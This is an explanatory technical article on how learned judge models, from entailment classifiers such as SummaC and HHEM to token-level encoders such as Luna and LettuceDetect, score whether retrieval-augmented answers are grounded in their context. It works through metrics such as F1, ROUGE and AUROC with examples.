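# Learned Evaluator Models for Measuring Whether RAG Answers Are Grounded in Their Context

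## What does it mean for an answer to be grounded, and why does exact matching not measure it?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using documents retrieved for it. A search component, the retriever, looks through a collection, such as a product manual or a set of contracts, for passages relevant to the question. These passages form the context, which the model receives along with the question. RAG has become standard in customer-facing chat applications, according to *RAGBench* (Friel, Belyi and Sanyal, 2024), a paper by three researchers at Galileo, which sells tools for evaluating such systems. Even with the context, the model can still add a detail from memory or garble a figure that it copies.

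An answer is grounded when the context supports everything the answer asserts. Any part that the context contradicts or fails to support is a hallucination. Checking answers by hand is slow, so developers often have a second model, called a judge, score the answer against the context.

RAGTruth, a collection of RAG answers in which people have marked the errors, contains an example of what the judge has to catch. Kovács and Recski (2025) print an abridged version in *LettuceDetect*. The question asks for an explanation of quartiles, the three cut points that divide ordered data into four equal parts. In the retrieved passage, the "Third quartile (Q3), also known as upper quartile," is the point that "splits lowest 75% (or highest 25%) of data". The model's answer contains the sentence "Finally, the third quartile (Q3) splits the highest 75% of the data." Annotators marked only "highest 75%"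 as an evident conflict with the passage.

### Grounded, correct, relevant and complete

Groundedness is different from truth, and an answer can have either without the other. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them by defining faithfulness as consistency with the source the model received, and factuality as accuracy about the world.

If a model summarises a news story and adds the name of the local police officer, which the story never mentions, *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) counts the name as a hallucination even if it is correct. It also counts the claim that a restaurant takes credit cards when the listing doesn't mention payment. The reason is that language models often get such details wrong, partly because what they learned in training goes out of date. These possibly true additions carry an extra label so that users with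 less strict requirements can choose not to count them. The label covers 1,928 of the 14,289 spans that annotators marked (13.5%), and 29% of those in question answering. A strict standard of groundedness therefore penalises a fair amount of text that a reader might find true and useful.

The opposite case is an answer that repeats a false document. *Can LLMs Be Trusted for Evaluating RAG Systems?* (Brehme, Ströhle and Breu, 2025) surveys 63 papers on RAG evaluation and lists FaithEval, a benchmark with the phrase "the moon is made of marshmallows" in its title. If the context contains that sentence and the model repeats it, the answer is grounded but false. The same is true if the model repeats an outdated price from last year's price list. Even an accurate groundedness score can't show that a document is wrong, but an operator can use it to tell whether an error came from the documents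 or from the model.

Context relevance and completeness are separate from groundedness, and Friel and colleagues give formulas for both. Context relevance is the share of the retrieved text that helps to answer the question. Completeness is the share of that helpful text that the answer uses. If R is the set of relevant sentences and U is the set of sentences the model drew on, completeness is the length of their overlap divided by the length of R. If the whole context is the three printed sentences of the quartiles passage, all of them are relevant. An answer that says only that the median divides the data into a lower and an upper half draws on one of the three, so it is fully grounded but its completeness is 1/3. An empty answer would also be trivially grounded, which is one reason not to optimise groundedness alone.

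People can still disagree about what counts as support under this definition. Niu and colleagues list "cooked onions" as a hallucination where the recipe calls only for onions, although many cooks would draw the same inference. Some models also took a blank field in a restaurant's listing as a "no", which the annotation rules treat as baseless. Such cases account for 1,642 marked spans, 11.5% of the total, so a different convention would noticeably change the measured rate of hallucination.

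Papers and products use several other names for nearly the same property. Friel and colleagues treat their term, adherence, as synonymous with faithfulness, groundedness and attribution. They define it as a yes-or-no value for the whole response, which passes only if the context supports all of its parts. Galileo's product documentation describes "context adherence" as a value at or near 1 when the response contains only information from the context, and at or near 0 when it does not. A score between 0 and 1 can mean either the share of the answer that the context supports or the probability that the context supports all of it. An answer with nine supported sentences and one invented sentence scores 0.9 if the score is a share, but fails under Friel and colleagues' definition.

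### What exact match and word overlap compare

Long before RAG, researchers scored question-answering systems by matching their answers against a reference answer that a person had written or selected. *SQuAD* (2016), a reading-comprehension dataset, set out two measures that are still used. Exact match is the percentage of answers that are identical to one of the reference answers after removing punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Token-overlap F1 gives partial credit. It ignores word order and divides twice the number of shared words by the total number of words in the answer and the reference.

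Even human answers often fail exact match. When one human answer to each question in the dataset was scored against the others, it matched exactly only 77.0% of the time, while its F1 was 86.8%. Most of the mismatches came from harmless extra words, such as "movement of the monsoon trough" for "monsoon trough".

ROUGE, a family of measures for summaries, works on the same principle. Lin, in *ROUGE*, defines ROUGE-N as the share of the reference's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that also occur in the candidate text. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. It combines recall, the length of this subsequence divided by the length of the reference, with precision, the same length divided by the length of the candidate. Lin shows why order matters with the reference "police killed the gunman".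 The candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" describe opposite events but get the same ROUGE-2 score, since each shares one pair of adjacent words with the reference. ROUGE-L gives the first 0.75 and the second 0.5.

In their usual form, all of these measures compare an answer with a reference answer and don't use the context. This is the wrong comparison for judging whether an answer is grounded, because an officer's name that is missing from the retrieved story would still earn credit if it appeared in the reference. A live system also answers new questions, for which no reference answer exists, but the context is always available.

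A more serious problem is that an answer can share words with the passage without making the same claim. By *SQuAD*'s rules, the false sentence about the third quartile has nine words and the passage's sentence has sixteen. They share eight, which is every word of the answer except "finally", so the F1 is 2 × 8 / (9 + 16) = 0.64. The word "highest" counts as a match even though the passage uses it for a different number.

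Now suppose there is a reference answer that reads "The third quartile (Q3) splits the lowest 75% of the data." The false sentence scores even higher. A faithful paraphrase such as "Three quarters of values fall below Q3" scores far lower because it shares only "of" and "Q3" with either text.

| Sentence | Supported by the passage? | F1 against the passage's sentence | F1 against the reference | ROUGE-L against the reference |
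|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Finally, the third quartile (Q3) splits the highest 75% of the data." | No | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| "Three quarters of values fall below Q3." | Yes | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.11 |

ROUGE-L here counts articles and weights precision and recall equally. Exact match gives both sentences zero. ROUGE-L's sensitivity to word order does not help, because the error replaces one word without changing the order.

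Researchers have used such scores to decide which answers are hallucinations. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines a common rule that labels an answer wrong if its ROUGE-L score is below 0.3. This rule would accept the false sentence above and reject the paraphrase. Three annotators checked 200 answers that a small Mistral model had given to real search queries. They confirmed only 40% of the answers that the ROUGE rule marked as wrong, compared with 74% of those marked as wrong by a language model prompted to act as a judge. Both methods caught about 96% of the real errors. The gap is wider than it would be in an ordinary sample because the researchers chose many answers on which the two methods disagreed. The model also answered from memory, without documents, so the study measured correctness rather than groundedness. But ROUGE would also penalize correct answers for their wording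 in a RAG system.

One could count the words an answer shares with the context instead of with the reference. Kulkarni and colleagues include such a measure, Knowledge-F1, but the 0.64 in the table shows its limits. They also tried a softer version, which compares numerical representations of word meaning in the answer and the source instead of the words themselves. On five sets of answers with human labels, its agreement with people ranged from 0.43 to 0.83, where they put chance at 0.50. Of the measures they tested, only GPT-4 as a judge agreed with people with any consistency.

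Overlap scores work well when the right answer is a literal string, such as a command flag or a version number. *Analyzing Quality-Latency-Resource Trade-offs in a Technical Documentation RAG Assistant Using LoRA Adaptation* (Palnikov and Gavrilova, 2026) tested a RAG assistant for the documentation of Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. Of its 785 test questions, 475 have answers of this kind, where a near miss is wrong. If the default port is 6443, for example, 6444 is an error. Overlap scores are unreliable for ordinary prose. One question asks which of two methods, CRDs or aggregated APIs, is easier to use. The reference answer is "CRDs are easier to use. Aggregated APIs are more flexible." The first sentence alone answers the question, but it gets an F1 of 0.67, lower than the false statement about quartiles.

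The study also measured how far F1 and groundedness differ across whole systems. Palnikov and Gavrilova compared two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and 20 versions of them fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model fixed. F1 compared each answer with the reference. A separate judge, GPT-5.4-mini, rated how well the context supported each answer, and the groundedness score was the share of answers rated 4 or more. In the main set-up, the version with the best F1 (0.617) had a groundedness of 0.818, while another version had the best groundedness (0.825) and an F1 of 0.615. Different versions also had the best F1 and the best groundedness in all ten combinations of retrieval and prompting that the study tried.

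That record is weaker evidence than it sounds. The gap in groundedness between the two winners was never more than 0.017, well inside the margins of error, and when 22 systems are nearly tied, two different measures will often pick different winners by chance. A comparison across model sizes in the same results is stronger evidence. The unmodified 8-billion-parameter model had a better F1 than nine of the ten LoRA versions of the smaller model, but lower groundedness than all ten. The individual gaps are small here too, and nobody checked the judge's ratings against human ones. The results suggest that F1 is a poor substitute for groundedness when choosing between systems, but they don't establish how poor.

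### The unit that receives a verdict

A judge can pass or fail the whole response, each sentence, or each token, which is a word or piece of a word that a language model processes as one item. In the quartiles case, the response, its sentence about the third quartile, and the tokens of "highest 75%" in that sentence all fail. Verdicts on small units can be combined into verdicts on larger ones. Friel and colleagues label a response as adherent only if every sentence has support, and Kovács and Recski join neighbouring tokens with a hallucination probability above 0.5 into a span.

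A whole-response verdict is stricter for longer answers. If each sentence had a 95% chance of being supported, independently of the others, a ten-sentence answer would pass only 60% of the time. Finer verdicts show a reader where to look, but they are harder to get right. Niu and colleagues score spans by counting the characters that both the judge and the human marked. A judge that marked the entire sentence about the third quartile would cover all 11 characters of the human span and 57 others, so only 16% of its marking would be correct. Their results for GPT-4-turbo, a model since superseded, show this effect. When prompted to find hallucinations, it had an F1 of 63.4% on whole responses and 28.3% on spans. Scores at different levels are not comparable, even for the same judge on the same answers.

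### Precision, recall, F1 and AUROC

F1 in those last figures summarises how often a judge's flags are right, instead of counting shared words. It is calculated from a table of counts. For example, a test might have 100 answers, 20 of which contain a hallucination according to the reference labels, the verdicts the test treats as correct.

| | Judge flags the answer | Judge passes the answer | Total |
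|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Grounded | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flags that are right, 16 of 24, or 0.67. Recall is the share of hallucinated answers that the judge finds, 16 of 20, or 0.80. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 0.73 and is low if either precision or recall is low. Accuracy is 88%, which overstates how good the judge is, since a judge that never flagged anything would reach 80%. A judge that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.20. Kulkarni and colleagues found that two of their automatic measures, at their best thresholds, flagged every answer in two of the datasets. The measures still had respectable scores because most answers in those datasets were hallucinated.

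These figures treat hallucinated answers as the positive class, the class the judge is meant to detect. If grounded answers are the positive class instead, the same table gives a precision of 72/76, a recall of 72/80 and an F1 of 0.92. Because the same judge gets a different F1 depending on this choice, an F1 means little unless its positive class is stated.

Most judges produce a graded score, which requires a threshold for flagging answers. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, evaluates the scores without one. It is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen hallucinated answer as more likely to be hallucinated than a randomly chosen grounded one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The table contains 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs. If the judge gives only a flag or a pass, it ranks 1,152 of them correctly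 and ties on 416, for an AUROC of 0.85. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged, and a high AUROC does not mean that a score of 0.8 can be read as an 80% probability.

AUROC also doesn't depend on how common hallucinations are, while precision depends on it heavily. If this judge catches 80% of hallucinated answers and wrongly flags 10% of grounded ones in every dataset, its precision would be 0.86 on RAGTruth, where 43% of responses contain a hallucination. Hallucination rates in RAGBench's datasets range from 1% to 20%, and at 1% its precision would be 0.07, or about twelve false alarms for every hallucination caught.

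## How does an entailment model score groundedness?

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. An NLI classifier takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and assigns the pair to one of three classes. The premise entails the hypothesis if someone who accepts the premise would conclude that the hypothesis is true. It contradicts the hypothesis if the two can't both be true, and otherwise it is neutral. For example, the premise "The third quartile, or upper quartile, separates the lowest 75% of the data from the rest" entails "The third quartile is also called the upper quartile." It contradicts "The third quartile separates the highest 75% of the data from the rest" and is neutral towards "Quartiles are more useful than averages."

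To judge an answer with such a classifier, a developer supplies the context as the premise and the answer, or one sentence of it, as the hypothesis. The classifier returns probabilities for entailment, contradiction and neutral that add up to 1, and the entailment probability is the groundedness score. Contradiction and neutral both lower the score, since a hallucination can either contradict the context or add something the context doesn't support. Treating the two alike loses little accuracy. In *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021), a method for checking news summaries with NLI, adding the contradiction probability improved accuracy by at most one percentage point.

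### From sentence pairs to one score

The simplest design feeds the whole context and the whole answer to the classifier as a single pair. Early attempts at this on summaries went badly, and one reached only 52% accuracy with two possible labels. Laban and colleagues traced the failure to a mismatch in length, because NLI datasets mostly pair single sentences. Their remedy has four steps:

1. Split the context into M pieces and the answer into N sentences.
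2. Run the NLI model on all M × N pairs and record each entailment probability, e(i, j), for context piece i and answer sentence j.
3. For each answer sentence, take the maximum of e(i, j) over the context pieces, on the assumption that one supporting piece is enough.
4. Take the mean of these N maxima, or their minimum, as the score of the answer.

Their own example has a document of four sentences and a summary of three, the last of which the document doesn't support.

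| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Maximum | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The bottom row has a mean of 0.67 and a minimum of 0.04. When an NLI model scored the full document and the full summary as one pair, it gave entailment a probability of 0.91 and missed the error.

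A single unsupported sentence lowers the mean less as the answer gets longer. The minimum matches the strict definition of groundedness, but one mistakenly low score from the NLI model can fail a grounded answer. If the model gave a low score to one supported sentence in fifty, independently of the others, the minimum would fail 18% of fully grounded ten-sentence answers. Laban and colleagues tested both methods on six sets of human-labeled summaries. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of consistent summaries that pass and the share of inconsistent ones that fail. The mean reached 72.1% and the minimum 68.8%, compared with 50% for guessing.

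A third option is to turn each sentence's probability into a yes or no before averaging, which gives the share of supported sentences. *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) tested two NLI models both this way and by averaging the raw probabilities, and the yes-or-no scores agreed significantly better with human ratings.

How much splitting helps depends on the NLI model's training data. A model trained only on MNLI, a general NLI dataset, improved from 56.4% on whole texts to 70.3% on sentence pairs. A model also trained on VitaminC, a fact-checking dataset built from Wikipedia edits, scored 72.1% either way. Splitting also slows scoring. On the same hardware, SummaC processed about 430 documents a minute, compared with 6,200 for an NLI model that took each document and summary as one pair.

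Laban and colleagues also built a version that replaces the maximum in step 3. It sorts all of a sentence's scores into 50 bins and applies a small trained layer to the counts, so a single outlier matters less. This raised balanced accuracy to 74.4%, but a low score no longer points to a particular pair of sentences.

### AIS, its automation and AlignScore

SummaC changed the unit that the NLI model scores. In the same period, *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues at Google, 2021) proposed a standard for human raters called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). Under AIS, a statement s is attributable to a source P if a typical listener would agree that "According to P, s".

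To apply the test, raters first see the output without the source and say whether they can understand all of it. They then see the source and say whether it supports everything in the output. The order matters because raters who can see the source tend to fill in the gaps in an unclear answer.

The test applies to what a sentence means in its conversation. If a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies "he was 25 years old", the rater checks the full claim that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* was released. A source that gives his birth date and the month of release supports the claim, even though the rater has to calculate his age from them.

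Human rating is expensive, so two further papers replaced the rater with an NLI model from *TRUE* (Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022), a comparison of consistency measures on 11 datasets. *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) scores each sentence against up to five snippets of evidence, keeps the highest score and averages over sentences, as SummaC does. It adds a step that rewrites each sentence to stand alone, so that "he" becomes "George Harrison". *Attributed Question Answering* (Bohnet, Tran and colleagues, 2022) combines the question and its short answer into the hypothesis. Its version, AutoAIS, counts an answer as attributable if the entailment probability is at least 0.5.

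Bohnet and colleagues then compared AutoAIS with the majority vote of five raters on 1,000 questions. Across question-answering systems, AutoAIS correlated with the raters at 0.96, while exact match correlated with them at only 0.45. AutoAIS therefore ranked the systems much as people did, but its absolute figures could still be off. For one system, it classified 39.9% of answers as attributable, compared with 46.9% for the raters. On single answers the correlation was much lower and varied from system to system, so the researchers warn against relying on individual scores.

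For AlignScore, published in 2023, Zha, Yang and colleagues trained one model on 4.7 million examples from seven tasks, including question answering, paraphrase detection and fact verification as well as NLI. They kept the maximum and the mean, but compared each sentence with chunks of roughly 350 tokens instead of single sentences, so the model could combine facts from neighbouring sentences.

### HHEM

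The Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) comes from Vectara, which sells a RAG platform. Users had downloaded it more than 3.5 million times by 2025, according to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025). The first version started from DeBERTa, a small encoder, according to the model card for Vectara's *hallucination evaluation model*. Vectara trained it first on NLI data, then on FEVER, VitaminC and PAWS. FEVER and VitaminC pair claims with evidence from Wikipedia, and PAWS pairs sentences that share most of their words but often differ in meaning. Galileo's Luna also starts from a model trained on entailment.

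HHEM takes the context and the entire answer as one pair, so it needs no aggregation. The order of the two texts matters because a summary can follow from a document without the document following from the summary. HHEM has no separate classes for contradiction and neutral. The first version produces one raw number x and converts it into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). Vectara treats a score below 0.5 as a likely hallucination.

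One of the card's sample scores shows that the threshold can be lenient. The premise "A man walks into a bar and buys a drink" with the hypothesis "A bloke swigs alcohol at a pub" scores 0.61 and passes. Strictly, the pair is neutral, since the drink may not have been alcoholic or the man may not have drunk it.

Vectara has since replaced the model several times. In an example from Vectara's *HHEM 2.1*, a summary names the director and writer of the film *Boyhood*, but the source passage names neither. The first version scored the summary at 0.98 and version 2.1 scored it at 0.26, though Vectara chose the example. Vectara also changed what the score means. According to its *HHEM v2*, the company adjusted the scores against human labels so that 0.8 means an 80% chance that the whole answer is consistent with the context, not that 80% of the answer is supported.

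### Where entailment fits RAG badly

A RAG answer often combines facts from several passages, but with the maximum in step 3, a sentence scores high only if a single piece supports all of it. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes, based on a source that lists the three films at 178, 179 and 201 minutes. If a retriever returned these figures in three separate passages, none of them would entail the total, and the correct sentence would get a low score. Larger pieces help when the facts are close together. The trained version of SummaC gained only 0.3 to 0.5 points when Laban and colleagues used blocks of two document sentences, but news summaries may need less combining than RAG answers do.

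Many answers also make sense only with the question. An NLI model given the fragment "25 years old" without the question can't determine whose age it is. Rewriting the answer as a full sentence solves this but requires another model, which can make mistakes. It is simpler to add the question to the input. In *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG*, Sardana (2025) tested HHEM on six RAG datasets and found that it did better with the question appended to the context in the premise than with the context alone. He gives no figure for the gain, and his labels marked whether answers were correct, which is not quite the same as whether they were grounded.

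An entailment model treats everything in the premise as evidence, so if the premise includes the question, the user's mistakes count as evidence too. For example, if someone asks why Harrison recorded his first solo album in 1975, the question would support an answer that repeats the wrong date. Bohnet and colleagues avoid this problem by putting the question in the hypothesis.

Some sentences assert nothing about the subject, such as "Happy to help!" or "Here are the main points." No document entails a greeting, so an NLI model tends to label it neutral, which the judge counts as unsupported. If the greeting scores 0.02 and three sound sentences score 0.98 each, the mean drops to 0.74 and the minimum to 0.02. Personal remarks cause a related problem. Honovich and colleagues examined 62 dialogue responses that at least one of their three best methods had misjudged, and found that a remark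 such as "I've never heard of stamps" caused the error in 10 of them.

Long contexts are a problem whether or not the judge splits them. The first HHEM accepts at most 512 tokens for the context and answer together, fewer than many RAG systems retrieve for one question. In *TRUE*, the best methods performed worse once the source exceeded 200 tokens, although two of them still had an AUROC above 0.825 on sources of more than 500 tokens. Splitting keeps each pair short but gives an unsupported sentence more chances to match something by accident. If the NLI model wrongly reports entailment for one unrelated pair in a thousand, and these errors are independent, an invented sentence has a 2% chance of getting a high maximum entailment score with 20 context sentences and a 39% chance with 500.

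Newer versions of HHEM accept much longer inputs but don't necessarily use them well. Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* reports results for the company's free model, HHEM-2.1-Open. On summaries of media interviews, the model caught 53% of hallucinated responses when the source was shorter than 4,608 characters and 33% when it was longer. Vectara attributes this drop to the model's origin in T5, which learned mostly from short texts. On summaries of meetings, however, the share the model caught rose from 35% to 67% with longer sources. The long and short sources were different documents with different errors, so the test can't isolate the effect of length.

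### Retrieving evidence for each statement

Deepchecks, another company that sells evaluation tools, published a method that handles both the greetings and the long contexts (Gerner, Madvil and colleagues, 2025, *ORION Grounded in Context*). It splits the answer into statements of at most 60 tokens, and a small classifier removes those that make no factual claim. For each remaining statement, a retriever searches the context for the most relevant chunks, taking as many as fit with the statement into 512 tokens. An NLI model scores the statement against those chunks. The method then combines the scores with extra weight on the low ones, as a compromise between the mean and the minimum.

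The search reduces accidental matches and means the NLI model no longer has to process the whole context. But if the search misses the evidence for a grounded statement, that statement will look unsupported. Claims that draw on several passages remain difficult to score because the published formula scores each chunk separately.

With publicly available components, the method reached an F1 of 0.72 on whole responses in RAGTruth. Deepchecks' current version reaches 0.83, but it uses a proprietary NLI model and better splitting and retrieval, so the gain is weak evidence that searching for each statement helps.

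The 0.83 also may not be comparable with the other methods' scores, because it may count grounded answers as the positive class. The paper presents it as a score for finding unsupported claims, which would make hallucinated answers the positive class. All ten other methods in the comparison do best on turning structured data into text, where hallucinations are most common. Deepchecks' method does worst there, scoring 0.72, and reaches 0.90 on question answering, where hallucinations are much rarer. Gerner and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of splitting formatted data and to a lack of such data in training. Counting grounded answers as the positive class would produce the same pattern, because F1 tends to be higher when the positive class is common.

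## How does a fine-tuned encoder turn question, context and answer into a score?

Off-the-shelf entailment models learn from pairs of short texts, which helps explain why they perform poorly on questions, greetings and long contexts. A developer can train one further on RAG answers with unsupported text labeled. The result is an encoder judge, a small model that takes the context, question and answer as one input and gives each token of the answer a probability of being supported.

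The encoder turns every token into a vector, a list of numbers, and updates the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention mixes information between tokens. Each token in an encoder can draw on the tokens before and after it, whereas a token in most generative models can draw only on those before it. After the last layer, the vector for "75%" in an answer about quartiles therefore reflects the passage, the question and the rest of the answer. A small final layer, the head, converts that vector into a probability.

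### Luna

*Luna* (Belyi, Friel and colleagues, 2024) describes a judge that Galileo built on this principle. The model has 440 million parameters. It starts from a version of DeBERTa-large that other researchers had trained on entailment, and it keeps that model's three-class head. The original head classifies a whole pair of texts, but Luna applies it to each answer token separately. Training raises the entailment output and lowers the contradiction output for supported tokens, and does the reverse for hallucinated ones. In use, Luna takes a token's entailment probability as the probability that the token is supported.

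The labels came from GPT-4-turbo, which judged the answers sentence by sentence, so every token in a partly supported sentence counts as unsupported. Transitions such as "Here are the main points" count as supported, and so do statements that the context lacks the answer. Luna can therefore learn to accept harmless sentences that an entailment model tends to reject. During training, Belyi and colleagues also removed and inserted context documents, swapped questions and answers between examples, and changed the labels to match. The same sentence can then be supported in one example and unsupported in another, so its wording alone doesn't reliably predict its label.

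### From windows to one score

A long context has to go through Luna in pieces. Suppose the context has C tokens, the question Q and the answer R, and the model takes at most L tokens at a time. Luna splits the input into windows, each of which contains the whole question, the whole answer and L − Q − R tokens of context. The number of windows is C / (L − Q − R), rounded up. In window i, answer token j gets a support probability p(i, j), and three steps turn these into a score:

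1. For each answer token, take the maximum over the windows: p(j) = maxᵢ p(i, j).
2. Take the minimum over the answer's tokens as the support for the whole answer: P_S = minⱼ p(j).
3. Subtract this from one to get the probability of a hallucination: P_H = 1 − P_S.

Galileo runs Luna with L = 512. In its speed tests, the question had 25 tokens and the answer 75, which leaves room for 412 tokens of context per window. A context of 3,800 tokens therefore needs ten windows. Short windows save time because attention compares every token with every other. Ten windows of 512 tokens involve about 2.6 million pairs, compared with 15.2 million for a single input of 3,900 tokens. On one mid-range graphics processor, switching to 512-token windows cut the time for 16,000 tokens from 1.79 seconds to 0.98.

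Belyi and colleagues illustrate the rule with an answer that says Washington, D.C. is the capital of the US and "was founded in 1791". The evidence for the two facts is in different parts of the context. The following table gives made-up probabilities for four words of such an answer and two windows.

| | "Washington" | "capital" | "founded" | "1791" | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
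| Window 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Maximum for each word | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Luna's rule gives the answer a support of 0.7 and a hallucination probability of 0.3. A judge that scored the whole response in each window before combining the windows would give it a support of 0.1 in each. The maximum of those scores is 0.1, so the judge would report a hallucination probability of 0.9 and wrongly flag the answer.

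For this to work, the training labels must also vary by window. Belyi and colleagues mark an answer token as supported only in windows that contain its evidence, and they mark general statements as supported in every window. The Washington example needs labels that link evidence to particular words, but GPT-4-turbo only listed the context sentences that support each answer sentence. Belyi and colleagues don't explain how they labelled a sentence whose evidence fell into two windows. Labelling by window should help when different sentences of an answer rely on different windows, but it is less clear that Luna learned to match parts of one sentence to different windows.

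### Where the pooling rule fails

Like SummaC, Luna has trouble with claims that combine facts from separate passages, such as the total running time of three films, because step 1 picks the best single window for each token.

Taking the maximum can also combine evidence about different things. Suppose one window of a report describes a company's Leeds office, and the next contains "The office has 40 staff" from a section on York whose heading fell outside the window. If the answer says that the Leeds office has 40 staff, the first window may support "Leeds" and the second "40 staff", so the false sentence passes.

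A contradiction in another window doesn't lower the score either. For example, a contract might allow termination with 30 days' notice, and an amendment at the end might change this to 60. If an answer says 30 days, the number might score 0.95 in the window with the original clause and 0.02 in the window with the amendment. Taking the maximum gives the number a final score of 0.95. An encoder that received both clauses together could at least learn that amendments override earlier text. Luna's head computes a probability of contradiction, but the published rule does not use it.

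The minimum in step 2 can raise more false alarms than SummaC's minimum over sentences, because an answer has many more tokens than sentences. If each supported token independently had a 1% chance of a mistakenly low score, a fully grounded answer of 100 tokens would trigger a false alarm 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Errors on neighbouring tokens tend to occur together, so the real rate should be lower, but it still rises with the length of the answer. A longer context has more windows, which make accidental matches more likely, as with entailment models. A threshold that suits short answers and short contexts may therefore be wrong for long ones.

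### The test on legal contracts

Belyi and colleagues used CUAD, a set of questions about full commercial contracts, to test the effect of context length. They compared Luna with a version that made one prediction for the whole response instead of one for each token. Both got worse as contracts got longer, but Luna's performance fell less. The table gives each model's performance relative to its own performance on contexts of up to 5,000 tokens.

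| Context length | Answers in the test | Luna | Response-level version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5,000 tokens | 223 | 100% | 100% |
| 5,000 to 16,000 tokens | 209 | 88% | 79% |
| Above 16,000 tokens | 78 | 68% | 56% |

The result is consistent with the argument for token-level pooling, but doesn't show that pooling was the cause. Token labels also provide more information per training example, which could have made Luna better regardless of how it combined the windows. Four methods that prompt GPT-3.5 kept between 88% and 96% of their performance in the middle range, at least as much as Luna. They failed completely above 16,000 tokens because GPT-3.5 couldn't take longer inputs. Current models can.

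The group with the longest contracts also has only 78 answers. In Galileo's legal data, 6% of answers contain a hallucination. At that rate, about five of the 78 would contain one, so one or two of those answers could change the result considerably.

Relative figures also don't show how good either version was to begin with. Belyi and colleagues don't say which metric these figures are based on, but elsewhere on this data they use AUROC, for which 0.5 is chance. If these figures are also AUROC, a judge that started at 0.85 and kept 68% would end at 0.58, only slightly above chance.

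### Learning how to combine the pieces

An encoder can also learn how to combine pieces of a long context, instead of following a fixed rule. The model in *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Halder and colleagues, 2025) divides the input into up to 32 chunks of context and 8 chunks of answer, each 256 tokens long. An encoder, RoBERTa-large, turns each chunk into a single vector. A further attention layer compares the vectors and produces one verdict for the whole answer.

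In principle, this design can combine evidence from distant chunks, which Luna can't do by taking a maximum. But it compresses 256 tokens into one vector before comparing the context with the answer, so an exact figure could easily get lost. It also doesn't show where an error is.

The test used summaries of book chapters that averaged about 5,100 tokens. GPT-4o had added an invented sentence to some summaries and reversed the meaning of a sentence in others, so that 52% of the 950 test summaries contained a hallucination. AlignScore, which also keeps the maximum over chunks, had a precision of 50%, about the same as flagging summaries at random. The new model had a precision of 54.5% and a recall of 73.2%.

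The paper also reports a balanced accuracy of 67% for the model, ten points above GPT-4o-mini, but this is inconsistent with the reported precision and recall. With 52% of summaries hallucinated, those imply a balanced accuracy of about 53%. The model also needs training data from the domain where it will be used. For now, there is little evidence that learned pooling solves the problem.

### The RAGBench encoder's three heads

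The RAGBench paper describes another Galileo encoder, which scores the retrieved documents as well as the answer. Friel and colleagues started from the same entailment model as Luna and added three single-layer heads. One head gives each answer token a probability of being supported. The other two estimate whether each context token is relevant to the question and whether the answer uses it. The last estimate is possible because the encoder attends in both directions, so a context token's vector also reflects the answer that comes after it.

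The heads need only one pass through the encoder, and counting tokens then gives three of the RAGBench measures. Suppose that, in a context of 200 tokens, the relevance head gives 80 tokens a probability above 0.5, the utilisation head does so for 50, and 40 tokens are in both groups. Context relevance is then 80/200, or 0.40. Utilisation, the share of the context that the answer uses, is 50/200, or 0.25. Completeness, the share of the relevant tokens that the answer uses, is 40/80, or 0.50. For groundedness, the model combines the probabilities of the answer tokens into a score for the whole response.

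As in Luna, the training labels apply to whole sentences, and each token takes the label of its sentence. All three heads share the encoder, so training on one kind of label can help the model predict the others. Relevance is the hardest to predict. The relevance head's root-mean-square error against GPT-4's labels ranged from 0.08 to 0.27 across the 12 datasets, and it was higher than the utilisation head's error in ten of them and equal in the other two. Friel and colleagues point out that predicting utilisation only requires comparing the context with the answer. To judge relevance, a model has to work out what would answer the question, and most retrieved passages are on the right topic whether they help or not.

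### LettuceDetect and longer inputs

Kovács and Recski simplified the design in LettuceDetect. They replaced DeBERTa with ModernBERT, a newer encoder that accepts up to 8,192 tokens, and skipped the entailment training. The input consists of the context, question and answer, separated by special tokens. Each answer token has the label 0 if RAGTruth's annotators marked it as supported and 1 if they marked it as hallucinated. The training loss ignores the context and question tokens, so the model uses them to classify the answer tokens but doesn't learn to classify them. The model comes in two sizes, with 150 million and 396 million parameters, and processes 30 to 60 examples a second on one GPU.

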